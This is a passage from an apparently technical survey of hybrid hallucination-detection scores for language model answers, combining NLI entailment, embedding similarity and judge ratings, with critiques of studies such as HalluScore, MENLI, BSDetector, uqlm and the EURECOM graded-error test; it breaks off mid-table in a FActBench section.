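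A veto lets one component reject a correct answer, so that component needs a low false positive rate. The NLI model in the HFS would be a poor choice for subtle errors like those in HaluEval, where it flagged every correct answer in Sinha's test. A veto also makes the score jump at the threshold, so a rise in contradiction probability from 0.49 to 0.51 may turn a small penalty into a rejection. Having a person review vetoed answers would reduce the harm from both problems.

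The handbook also describes rules that use only how the models rank on each component. In a simple version, models are compared two at a time, and the winner is the one that is better on components with more than half of the total weight. This prevents a huge lead on one component from making up for several defeats, but it also ignores how small a lead is. With only two components, the rule just ranks the models by the heavier one. Without the judge, entailment has 62.5% of the weight in Hasan's data, so Gemini Pro, which leads on entailment, would come first. It would beat Mistral-7B even though it is only 0.015 ahead on entailment and is 0.079 behind on similarity.

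### HalluScore

A geometric mean can't rescue a score with poor components. HalluScore, which Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, proposed in May 2026, uses this formula:

HalluScore = (1 − error rate)^0.4 · coherence^0.3 · (1 − fabrication rate)^0.3

The error rate is the fraction of an answer's claims that contradict verified facts, and the fabrication rate is the fraction that can't be traced to any source. Coherence is the average cosine similarity between the answer's own sentences. If one claim in ten is contradicted, two in ten are untraceable and coherence is 0.6, the score is 0.96 × 0.86 × 0.94, or about 0.77.

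Two of these components are close to what an entailment check measures, and they may overlap, since a contradicted claim may also have no supporting source. The third, coherence, has little to do with facts, since an answer that repeats the same falsehood in every sentence is perfectly coherent. It is also measured by comparing pairs of sentences, which a one-sentence answer doesn't have. Cherif gives contradictory explanations of the weights, saying both that they give factual errors the most importance and that they balance the three components equally.

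Cherif tested HalluScore on 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On a held-out test set, HalluScore had a correlation of 0.103 with an automatic measure of quality that matched answers to known correct ones, so it accounted for about 1% (0.103 squared) of the variation in that measure.

Before a correction, the correlation was −0.208, so better answers tended to get lower scores. Cherif attributes this to two detection methods whose scores were reversed and had to be flipped. One of them, semantic entropy, treats differences in meaning between a model's answers to the same question as a sign of error. But these small models often repeated the same popular misconception, and their answers varied more when they were right.

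The other method looks for evidence in outside sources. Flipping its scores seems to have made it worse overall. Its AUROC across all 600 answers was 0.454 after the flip, which implies 0.546 before. It would be safer to choose a direction separately on a labelled sample and then test it on new answers.

Cherif gives a p-value of 0.04 for the correlation of 0.103. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero by chance if the two measures are unrelated, and researchers often treat values below 0.05 as significant. Cherif reports using 70% of the answers for training and 30% for testing, which leaves 180 for the test. The usual calculation is

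t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = 0.103 × √178 / √0.989 ≈ 1.38

For 180 answers, this gives a p-value of about 0.17. A p-value of 0.04 would require about 400 answers, which is closer to the size of the training set (420).

Even 0.17 may be too favourable. The four models answered the same questions, so their answers aren't independent. The share of wrong answers also ranged from 2.5% on school science questions to 93% on questions about popular misconceptions. A component whose scores differed between these sets could correlate with quality without detecting any errors within either set. The result is therefore very weak evidence that HalluScore works, at least on small models.

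### A small change of weights in DIALFORK

*DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what a geometric mean can do, and how its weights can still determine the ranking when scores are close. The benchmark covers a different kind of error, in which an assistant departs from the procedure it should follow, for example by announcing that it has booked an apartment viewing before asking which apartment the user wants. A detector must find the turn where the conversation first goes wrong, or report that it never does.

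The score combines four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of them, weighted 0.35 each, measure how close the detector's guess is to the turn with the real error in a faulty conversation, and how late any false alarm comes in a correct one. The other two, weighted 0.15 each, are the share of faulty conversations the detector flags and the share of correct ones it leaves alone.

A detector that always picks the last turn is useless, but a weighted sum would give it 48 out of 100 because it flags every faulty conversation and its false alarms come as late as possible. Its geometric mean is 0 because it gets the lowest possible score on the other two measures.

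Among detectors that had the official procedure to work from, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma4-31B were almost tied. Llama located the errors more precisely and raised fewer false alarms, but the false alarms it did raise came earlier. Recalculating their scores from the published measures gives:

| Weight of each turn measure | Weight of each flagging measure | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
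| 0.40 | 0.10 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 79.6 | 78.0 |

Burdisso and colleagues report that Llama leads by 0.03 points with the chosen weights, but moving 0.05 of weight from each flagging measure to each turn measure puts Gemma first. The best detectors without access to the procedure stay the same across this range of weights, as does the order of the best detectors in the three test settings.

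### Using the components in stages

An evaluator can use the three measurements in sequence instead of combining them in one formula. Similarity can be used to find the relevant parts of the reference, an NLI model can check the answer against them, and a judge can handle any unclear cases. Similarity works well for finding text on the right subject, and when it is used only for that, a false answer doesn't score higher for resembling the reference.

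In *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, Yang and Huang (2026) tested the first two stages on answers that depend on facts from more than one document. In one example, one passage states that a city is a capital and another names the country it is in. An NLI model scored the claim that the city is that country's capital at 0.03 given only the first passage, 0.12 given only the second, and 0.63 given both.

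Their system works in four steps:

1. It cuts the documents into short chunks and uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, Hasan's embedding model, to find chunks with similar meanings.
2. It joins related chunks into groups, giving priority to links that connect different clusters of evidence.
3. A relevance model estimates how much each group has to do with the answer, and the system rescales these estimates so that they sum to 1.
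4. An NLI model tests the answer against each group. The final score is the average entailment score, weighted by relevance, and the system accepts answers that score above 0.4.

For example, if two groups have relevance shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and entailment scores of 0.84 and 0.05, the final score is 0.68. This is still a weighted sum, but it combines only entailment scores. The weights vary with the answer, so an irrelevant passage has little influence.

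On the hardest questions, a small NLI model's accuracy rose from 52.5%, barely better than guessing, to about 82%, but only to 63.1% without the grouping step. A stronger model with about a billion parameters gained less, rising from 78.3% to 85.0%, and one with 11 billion fell slightly, from 81.1% to 80.2%, probably because it could already connect the facts by itself. Yang and Huang built this test specifically for answers that combine two documents, so it favours their method. On HaluEval, the same small system was right only 58% of the time.

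Earlier work used similarity or entailment to prepare the evidence for a judge. In *SIFiD*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) scored each sentence of an article by its closest match in the summary, kept those above a threshold along with their neighbours, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the shortened article supported the summary. Filtering removed more than 60% of the sentences on average, and the judge's balanced accuracy across six datasets rose from 78.8% to 79.9%.

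Nearly all of that gain came from one dataset, where summaries could also fail for leaving out key points or including unnecessary ones. On the other five, the average hardly changed. The older GPT-3.5 did not clearly benefit, and Yang and colleagues suggest it had trouble with the less fluent text. The filter is therefore mainly a way to save money without losing accuracy, which is useful for evaluating thousands of long documents.

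An evaluator could add the third stage by accepting claims with an entailment probability above 0.9, rejecting those with a contradiction probability above 0.9, and sending the rest to a judge along with the selected passages. Suppose the NLI model classifies 700 of 1,000 claims, 95% of them correctly, and the judge classifies the other 300, 90% of them correctly. Overall accuracy is then 93.5%, and the judge checks only 30% of the claims.

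Later stages can't correct an earlier mistake if they never receive the claim. In this example, 35 of the 65 errors are confident NLI verdicts that the judge never reviews. A missing passage is just as serious, because the NLI model and the judge may both label a true claim unsupported. An evaluator can estimate these errors by sending the judge a random sample of the claims the NLI model settled, and by checking some rejected claims against the full reference.

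### Choosing a checker by predicted risk

Another way to save work is to predict which answers are risky and use expensive checks only on those. Cherif proposes a router that estimates the risk from features such as the answer's length, its subject and whether it contains numbers or citations. The router sends low-risk answers to an NLI model, medium-risk ones to a check of whether five answers to the same question agree, and high-risk ones to a check in which the model rates its own claims:

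| Check | Share of answers | Extra model runs | AUROC on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 40% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Agreement between answers | 25% | 5 | 0.638 |
| Self-rating | 35% | 5 | 0.688 |

Routing needs an average of three extra runs per answer, compared with five when using self-rating for everything. Cherif reports an AUROC of 0.634 for the router and calls the 7.8% loss from self-rating modest. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the router loses about 29% of self-rating's advantage over chance.

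The 0.634 was estimated rather than measured, by averaging the three AUROCs in the table, weighted by the shares of answers. A router that assigned answers at random in the same proportions would get the same estimate, so the figure is not evidence that predicting risk helps.

The router's true AUROC could be higher or lower than the estimate, which Cherif calls an upper bound. Each check's AUROC was measured on all 600 answers, and the check may do better or worse on the answers the router sends it. A combined AUROC also compares answers scored by different checks, so it depends on whether a score of 0.6 from the NLI model means the same as 0.6 from self-rating. Testing the router on new labelled answers, alongside a random router that sends the same share of answers to each check, would show whether predicting risk improves the result.

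## Weights fitted to graded answers

Hasan set the weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by hand. An evaluator who has some graded answers can instead search for the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones. This usually helps a little, but the best weights vary a lot between tasks.

### How to fit the weights

The evaluator has people grade a set of answers, computes every component for each answer, and then chooses an objective for the weights to maximize. AUROC is a good choice if the score will flag wrong answers at a threshold the evaluator hasn't picked yet. If the objective is F1, the evaluator has to fit the threshold along with the weights, because F1 depends on both. For a score that ranks answers by quality, the objective can be its correlation with human ratings.

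With three components, a computer can try every combination of weights in steps of 0.1, since only 66 combinations sum to 1. Making the weights sum to 1 doesn't limit the possible rankings, because multiplying them all by the same positive number wouldn't change the order of the answers.

Here is a small example with two components and four graded answers:

| Answer | Grade | Entailment | Similarity |
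|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | Right | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If entailment has a weight below 0.25, answer D scores highest and the AUROC is 0.5. Between about 0.28 and 0.74, both right answers score higher than both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. Above 0.75, C scores higher than B and the AUROC falls to 0.75. The search could return either 0.3 or 0.7, since both give an AUROC of 1 on these four answers.

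The evaluator then has to test the weights on answers that were not used to choose them, because the chosen weights will partly fit chance features of the sample. A common method is five-fold cross-validation, which divides the graded answers into five parts, fits the weights on four, tests them on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. In a study like Hasan's, where four models answer the same 100 questions, all four answers to a question should go in the same part. Otherwise the test answers will resemble the ones used for fitting, and the test will overstate how well the weights work.

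### Why the fitted weights are unstable

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of AUROC. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045, which is as large as many of the gains from combining components. Two sets of weights tested on the same answers share much of this error, so the difference between them is less uncertain than it would be on separate samples, but small differences are still mostly due to chance.

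The number of answers with the rarer grade limits how precisely the weights can be estimated. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) report in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 94% of one set of questions correctly. A random sample of 100 of its answers to those questions would contain about six wrong ones, and the weights would depend on whatever those six had in common. It would be better to grade extra answers that look doubtful, as long as the final test uses a representative sample.

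Correlated components also make the fitted weights poor evidence of how important each component is. Suppose entailment and similarity have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.9. A score with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then has a correlation of 0.98 with one that swaps them, so the two scores rank answers almost identically and fit the grades about equally well. Even if the components have a correlation of 0.55, roughly what Hasan's figures imply, the two scores have a correlation of 0.91. A few more graded answers could move the best weights a long way without changing the scores much, which matters little to someone who only wants a good score.

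### MENLI: mixing entailment with similarity

Chen and Eger made an early systematic test of such mixtures. They combined an NLI score N with an existing metric M, such as BERTScore, after min-max normalisation:

C = w · N + (1 − w) · M

They tried values of w from 0.1 to 0.9 and checked how well the resulting score correlated with human ratings and whether it was robust to deliberate errors.

For the second test, they made two variants of a reference sentence, a paraphrase with the same meaning in different words and a near-copy with an error. For example, where the reference has a country's trade as "more than $100 billion a year", the paraphrase has the number in words and the near-copy has $814 billion. A metric passes if it scores the paraphrase higher. Nine types of error changed the content, for instance by replacing a name or adding a negation. Three others, such as typos, affected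 only the language.

This is a hard test for similarity metrics, which tend to favour near-copies. The table shows how some metrics did on their own on translations into English. Guessing would pass 50% of the time.

| Metric | Passed, all errors | Passed, content errors | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 34.3% | 28.7% | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.62 |
| NLI, first model | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.45 |
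| NLI, second model | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.44 |

NLI was much better at detecting errors, while BERTScore correlated better with human ratings of ordinary translations, so a mixture could do both. On average, the best trade-off came with w between 0.2 and 0.3, which improved correlation with human ratings by 5–6% and robustness to errors by 14–16% in relative terms. For BERTScore with w at 0.2, the score on the error test rose from 65% to about 81%, and the correlation rose from 0.62 to about 0.645. Raising w further increased robustness with diminishing returns, and above 0.5 the correlation with human ratings generally fell.

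NLI seems to add something that another similarity metric would not. When Chen and Eger mixed BERTScore with other standard metrics instead of NLI, agreement with people barely improved and robustness often got worse.

Copying the 0.2 into a factual score would be a mistake. People who rate translations care about fluency, which NLI largely ignores, and a good translation has to say everything the reference says, while a factual answer can leave most of it out. The best weight also changed with the task in Chen and Eger's results. It was 0.8 for summaries, where NLI alone agreed with people about as well as the best standard metrics did.

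Chen and Eger chose these weights from the same results that they used to measure the gains, which slightly overstates them. The effect is probably small, because they had only one weight to choose and averaged over many datasets. They did check for this problem in their choice of NLI formula, and found that choosing it without the dataset under test changed the average results by less than 4%.

### The same mixture on question answering

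Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, fitted a similar mixture to detect errors in language model output. They combined scores from an NLI model with cosine similarities from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model used in the HFS. Their data came from the three parts of HaluEval, which cover answers to questions, replies in conversations, and summaries. For each part, they chose the weight with the best AUROC on 1,000 graded texts and tested it on 2,000 others.

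| Task | Fitted NLI weight | AUROC, similarity alone | AUROC, NLI alone | AUROC, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.4 | 0.736 | 0.795 | 0.873 |
| Dialogue | 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| Summaries | 0.3 | 0.528 | 0.567 | 0.574 |

The mixture clearly helped on the first two tasks. On summaries, its lead over NLI was within the margin of error, so the fitted weight of 0.3 means very little there.

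These figures support a score like the HFS less strongly than they seem to, since Faujdar and Kadvani counted high similarity as a sign that an answer was *wrong*. They did so because HaluEval's deliberately plausible errors tend to overlap more with the source than the true answers do. If high similarity were counted as a sign that an answer was right, as is usual, its AUROC on question answering would be only 0.264, and a search limited to positive weights would probably have given it almost no weight.

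The fitted mixture therefore learned a peculiarity of HaluEval, and it could fail badly elsewhere. Its risk score for question answering is

risk = 0.4 · (1 − entailment) + 0.6 · similarity

A correct answer with an entailment probability of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 gets a risk of 0.52. An irrelevant remark about airline safety, with an entailment probability of 0 and a similarity of 0.05, gets 0.43, a lower risk than the correct answer. Testing on held-out texts couldn't reveal this problem, because those texts came from the same collection as the ones used to fit the weights, but scoring a few off-topic answers would.

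Improving a component can also help more than adjusting its weight. On summaries, the NLI model received only the first 800 characters of the source, which typically had about 3,500. When Faujdar and Kadvani cut the source into pieces and checked each sentence of the summary against all of them, NLI's AUROC rose from 0.567 to 0.683. Adding similarity had raised it by only 0.007. The new method needed about twenty times as many NLI checks but still ran on a laptop.

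### Ensembles in shared tasks

Many other mixtures come from shared tasks, competitions in which teams test their systems on the same labelled data. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes one called SHROOM, in which 42 teams had to detect fluent but inaccurate text in translations, paraphrases and definitions. Five people labelled each of its 4,000 texts.

Mehta, Hoblitzell and colleagues (2024), in *Halu-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, merged the outputs of several models with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the result. Their entry came first in one of the two tracks and second in the other. Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, also got their best results by combining models, one for NLI and one trained to detect hallucinations. The combination was right 77.8% of the time in one track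 and 79.9% in the other. Sanayei, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *MARiA at SemEval 2024 Task-6*, tried language models, NLI and cosine similarity, the same three methods that Hasan later used.

More complicated combinations did not always perform better. Maksimov, Konovalov and Glinskii (2024) found that an ensemble made only of existing NLI models beat more elaborate systems. In *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* (2024), a group of language models that judged one another's outputs fell short of expectations, while plain similarity did moderately well. Labels were also scarce, so Arzt, Azarbeik and colleagues (2024), in *TU Wien at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, had to generate some automatically to train models that combined their detectors. Any mistakes in such labels can carry over into the weights.

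In the 2025 competition, Mu-SHROOM, teams had to mark the exact words that were wrong, in 14 languages. Some teams imitated a group of human annotators instead of using weights. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one model identify passages that might be wrong and three others vote on them. This method placed first in Arabic and Basque. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a similar approach, with several models playing different roles.

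These rankings are encouraging but hard to interpret. The teams used different models, prompts and training data as well as different ways of combining scores, so a high rank doesn't show how much the combination contributed.

### BSDetector: similar ingredients without a reference

A mixture can also work without a reference if it compares a model's answer with other answers that the model gives to the same question. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced an early version called BSDetector. It generates five extra answers and compares each with the original in two ways. An NLI model gives the probability that the two do not contradict each other (s), and an exact-match test gives 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise (r). The results go into a consistency score:

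consistency = average of (0.8 · s + 0.2 · r)

BSDetector then asks the model twice whether its original answer is correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "I am not sure" as 0.5 and "Incorrect" as 0. The average of the two replies is the self-rating, and the final score is

confidence = 0.7 · consistency + 0.3 · self-rating

Suppose four of the five extra answers are identical to the original (s = 1) and the fifth contradicts it (s = 0.1). Consistency is then (4 + 0.08)/5 = 0.816. If the model replies "Correct" and then "I am not sure", the self-rating is 0.75 and the confidence is about 0.80.

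Multiplied out, the weights are 0.56 for NLI, 0.14 for exact match and 0.30 for the model's self-rating. The result is close to Hasan's formula, and Chen and Mueller also set the weights by hand. The combined score did better than self-rating alone on all four of their question sets. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, its AUROC on general-knowledge questions was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for self-rating.

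However, fixed weights didn't suit every question set. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the full mixture had an AUROC of 0.769, but replacing its consistency measure with simple word overlap raised this to 0.857. On the general-knowledge questions, the same change lowered it from 0.817 to 0.650. The paper also recommends raising the 0.7 for a model with trustworthy self-ratings, but this is backwards, because a higher value gives those ratings less influence.

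### uqlm: fitting the weights

Bouchard and Chauhan, then both at CVS Health, extended this idea in a free toolkit called uqlm. Its scorers use agreement between answers, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, and judge ratings. An evaluator supplies graded answers, and the toolkit searches for the scorer weights that maximise AUROC or F1.

They tested it on six sets of 1,000 questions about mathematics, common sense, science and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both old models, answered each question once, plus 15 more times for comparison. The judges had no reference answers. The table gives five-fold cross-validated F1 scores for Gemini's answers. F1 here measures how well a scorer identifies correct answers, not errors.

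| Question set | Fitted ensemble | Best single scorer | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CSQA | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| SVAMP | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| PopQA | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The ensemble beat the best single scorer on one set, equalled it on two and did worse on three. Both averaged about 0.72. The ensemble may still be worth the extra work, because the best single scorer is known only after the test. An evaluator who has to choose one in advance may pick one that does much worse, while the ensemble was never far behind the best.

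That argument is weaker than it seems, because the graded answers used to fit the ensemble could also be used to choose a single scorer. The choice wouldn't have been very hard here, because the best scorer was always one of the two that use an NLI model to compare a language model's answers with each other.

The judges did badly. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, Gemini answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82. The best judge's F1 was only 0.60, and the best AUROC for any judge was 0.51, which is close to guessing. Bouchard and Chauhan expected that newer models might make better judges. A low weight for the judge in one of these ensembles would therefore not justify a low weight for a strong judge that has a reference.

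They also tried logistic regression, which is Platt scaling applied to several components at once:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁n₁ + b₂n₂ + …)))

The n's are the components and the b's are the fitted weights, which can be negative and needn't sum to 1. Most of the single scorers did better than this combination, so Bouchard and Chauhan left it out of their results. They don't explain its poor performance, which is surprising because logistic regression could match any single scorer's ranking by giving all the others a weight of zero.

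### A larger test in 2026

Chauhan and colleagues returned to the question with a much broader test, which comes closest to fitting weights for all three of Hasan's ingredients. Their scorers include NLI, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cosines and the model's judgment of its own answers, but NLI and similarity again compare the answer with ten others from the same model rather than with a reference. They used four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with questions about mathematics and general knowledge, programming tasks, and short articles about rivers and mushrooms. They used references only to grade the answers.

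In 30 of 32 combinations of model and question set, the best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer, mostly by 0.01 to 0.07. Chauhan and colleagues point out that they picked the best single scorer using the test results, which makes it look better than it would in practice. But they also picked the best of four kinds of ensemble that way, so a fairer comparison uses the same kind throughout. In their published figures, rounded to two decimals, the ordinary weighted average beats the best single scorer in 24 cases, ties in 6 and loses in 2. Logistic regression beats it in 25, ties in 5 and loses in 2, so the method that failed in the earlier study now works well. This may be partly because the new version tunes a penalty that discourages large weights.

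In one of its two losses, on a set of mathematics problems, the weighted average reached an AUROC of only 0.80, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's probability that its own answer was true reached 0.86. Putting all the weight on that one scorer would have given 0.86, but the search probably never came close to that combination. It tried 1,000 combinations, which isn't many for more than 15 weights. A score with three components doesn't have this problem because it has far fewer weights to search.

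The ensembles needed few graded answers. The weighted average usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, and logistic regression after 200 to 300. Gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the previous ones, was more prone to overfitting. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims about rivers, gradient boosting's AUROC on new claims fell from 0.675 to 0.669 when the training data grew from 20% to 70% of the set.

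Ensembles of scorers that compare several answers beat the best single scorer of that type in 19 of 20 cases, but ensembles of scorers based only on the model's word probabilities did so in 11 of 20, probably because those scorers all measure much the same thing.

The weighted average ranked answers about as well as logistic regression, but its scores were much less accurate as probabilities. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to one set of difficult factual questions, both methods had an AUROC of 0.83. The average gap between the score and the share of correct answers was 0.42 for the weighted average and 0.08 for logistic regression. An evaluator who wants a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being correct should use logistic regression or calibrate the weighted average afterwards.

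Fitted ensembles also worked fairly well on related questions. When Chauhan and colleagues trained an ensemble on one question set and tested it on another from the same field, such as mathematics, its AUROC fell by at most 0.03. It still beat the best single scorer in 23 of 28 cases. They did not test whether weights transfer from mathematics to factual questions, or from one model's answers to another's. Until someone tests this, an evaluator who adds a new model to a comparison should grade some of its answers before reusing the old weights.

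## Testing whether a hybrid score tracks the truth

Even well-fitted weights don't prove that a score measures accuracy. That takes a comparison with something outside the score, which Hasan didn't make for the HFS. A good hybrid score should pass five tests:

- It agrees with experts' grades on answers that played no part in building it.
- It falls steadily as someone puts more errors into a correct answer.
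- It does better than its best single component.
- It gets worse if the evaluator removes any one component.
- It gets worse if random numbers replace a component.

Expert grades and inserted errors test whether the score tracks accuracy. The other comparisons test whether combining the measures was worthwhile, since a hybrid can track accuracy well and still do no better than its entailment component alone.

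### Expert grades on new answers

The most direct test is to have experts grade a sample of new answers and compare their grades with the scores. One summary figure isn't enough, because two metrics can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five fact-checking models on 14 sets of human-labelled claims. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. Yet on five of the sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of these two models were flagged by both. On one set, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 68% of the supported claims and 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's figures were nearly the reverse.

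The two models also misjudged 26% and 20% of the pairs of systems they compared. They either found a difference where the human labels showed none or missed a real one, but never reversed a pair that the labels clearly separated. Godbole and Jia advise users to check a metric by hand on each new subject before relying on it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example in which judges' errors on one model's answers reversed a ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two judge models put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them.

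*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses a sample graded by both people and the judge:

true accuracy = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If these are 0.9 and 0.7 and the judge passes 66% of the answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 60%. The same formula works for a hybrid score with a pass threshold.

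But when Fiedler used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the correction made the biology result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. Experts should therefore grade some answers from every model in the comparison.

### The EURECOM test with graded errors

Expert grading is slow, so Gharsallah and colleagues, at the French research institute EURECOM, tested metrics on answers with known amounts of error. They made these answers in five steps:

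1. A language model paraphrases a correct reference answer. The result is level A0.
2. A program finds the details in it, such as names, dates and quantities, and leaves out any that share words with the question.
3. A language model ranks the details by importance, and the program keeps roughly the top 80%.
4. The program divides these into four groups, each with a mixture of more and less important details.
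5. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible but false details. A1 contains the errors from one group and A4 the errors from all four.

For example, A0 dates the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776. A1 changes the date to August 5, 1776, A2 changes it to August 5, 1781, and by A4 the answer also describes the colonies as escaping Spanish rule.

With 100 questions, this gave 500 answers. A good metric's scores should fall from each level to the next, so the ideal correlation between score and level is −1.

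| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims, checked by a language model (Ragas) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Separate claims, checked by an NLI model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Separate claims, checked by an NLI model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Direct rating, best of six judges | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Direct rating, weakest of six judges | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

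Five levels give ten pairs of answers per question. Ignoring ties, a tau of −0.95 means about one pair in 40 is in the wrong order, and −0.70 means about one in seven.

The judges also had the reference answer, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference. Model size doesn't explain it either, since Llama 3.3 70B did better when it only split the answers into claims for an NLI model to check than when it rated the answers itself.

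The most likely explanation is that the claim-based methods count errors, and the levels differ in their number of errors. The average Ragas score fell from 1 at A0 to about 0.2 at A4, close to the share of details the procedure leaves unchanged. The judges had to choose a whole number from 1 to 5. In the rubric from *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2025), an answer with "multiple factual inaccuracies" gets 2, a description that could fit A2, A3 or A4.

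The test therefore favours metrics that count errors. For example, the A3 answer to the question of who breaks a tie in the US Senate correctly names the vice president, but cites the wrong part of the Constitution and gets a date wrong. A judge that gives this answer a good rating scores worse on the test, though a reader who wanted to know who breaks the tie would probably also rate it well.

The levels may also be unevenly spaced. Two evaluators compared the artificial errors with errors written by an expert and usually had no clear preference, but their agreement was low (kappa of 0.11). The judges were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might do better.

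Gharsallah and colleagues didn't test a weighted hybrid, but anyone could apply their procedure to one and examine each component separately. Similarity would probably contribute little. In *CTest-Metric* (2026), which used reports on CT scans, inserting multiple errors lowered BERTScore by only 0.02, but lowered two clinical metrics by 0.61 and 0.40. If similarity had a weight of 0.3, a fall of 0.02 would lower the hybrid score by 0.006.

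### Changes that should make no difference

When someone inserts errors into an answer, its score may fall only because the wording changed. To check this, an evaluator can also make wording changes that don't affect the answer's accuracy, which should leave the score almost the same.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) compared how metrics' scores changed when summaries were corrected and when GPT-4 reworded them without changing the facts. Some metrics' scores, including those of one based on NLI, changed more after the rewording than after the corrections. Adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" could also raise the scores of several metrics.

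A prompted GPT-4o-mini was least affected by these changes, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the sources were ordinary Wikipedia text, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one 0.2% of the time. When the sources contained deliberate falsehoods and the unsupported summary was true, it did so 3.1% of the time.

### Comparing the hybrid with its components

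A component can contain useful information and still make the hybrid worse if its weight is too high. Suppose entailment has a correlation of 0.6 with experts' grades and similarity has 0.3, their errors are unrelated, and both have the same standard deviation. The table shows the combined score's correlation with the grades:

| Similarity component | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
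| Kept | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Removed | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Replaced by random numbers | 0.42 | 0.58 |

With equal weights, replacing similarity with random numbers makes the hybrid score much worse, so it passes that test. But removing similarity makes the score slightly better, and reducing similarity's weight to 0.2 works best.

Replacing a component with random numbers makes a score worse in two ways, by removing the component's information and by adding noise. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) makes the same point about neural networks, where replacing a part's output with random values does more harm than replacing it with a well-chosen constant. In a weighted sum, a constant adds the same amount to every answer's score, so the ranking is the same as if the component were removed.

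The random-number test is still useful for detecting a component that is already noise. Shuffling the component's values among the answers keeps their spread but breaks their connection to the answers. If the component was noise, shuffling makes no difference on average. Hasan's artificial judge ratings would probably fail this test.

Removing one component at a time can make important components look unnecessary. If entailment and a judge with the same reference reach similar verdicts, removing either may barely affect the score, although removing both would ruin it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that results from these tests apply to the benchmark tested and may not hold on another. As with fitted ensembles, the evaluator should choose the best single component on one set of answers and compare it with the hybrid on a different set.

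### FActBench: a unanimous vote in medicine

*FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) tested a hybrid score on medical texts written by six language models. The texts were summaries of research articles, summaries for the general public, answers based on supplied sources, and answers from memory.

The hybrid splits a text into single facts and checks each one twice, with an NLI model and with GPT-4o mini, which reasons step by step. Both checks use the source document first, then Wikipedia for any rejected facts. A fact counts as correct only if both checks accept it, so the hybrid has no weights. The score is the percentage of facts that pass.

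Afzal and colleagues compared it with FActScore, a popular 2023 metric that reports the share of facts Wikipedia supports. People with medical training also graded 80 of the texts from 1 to 100, with two graders per text:

| Task | FActScore | GPT-4o mini | NLI | Both agree | Experts |
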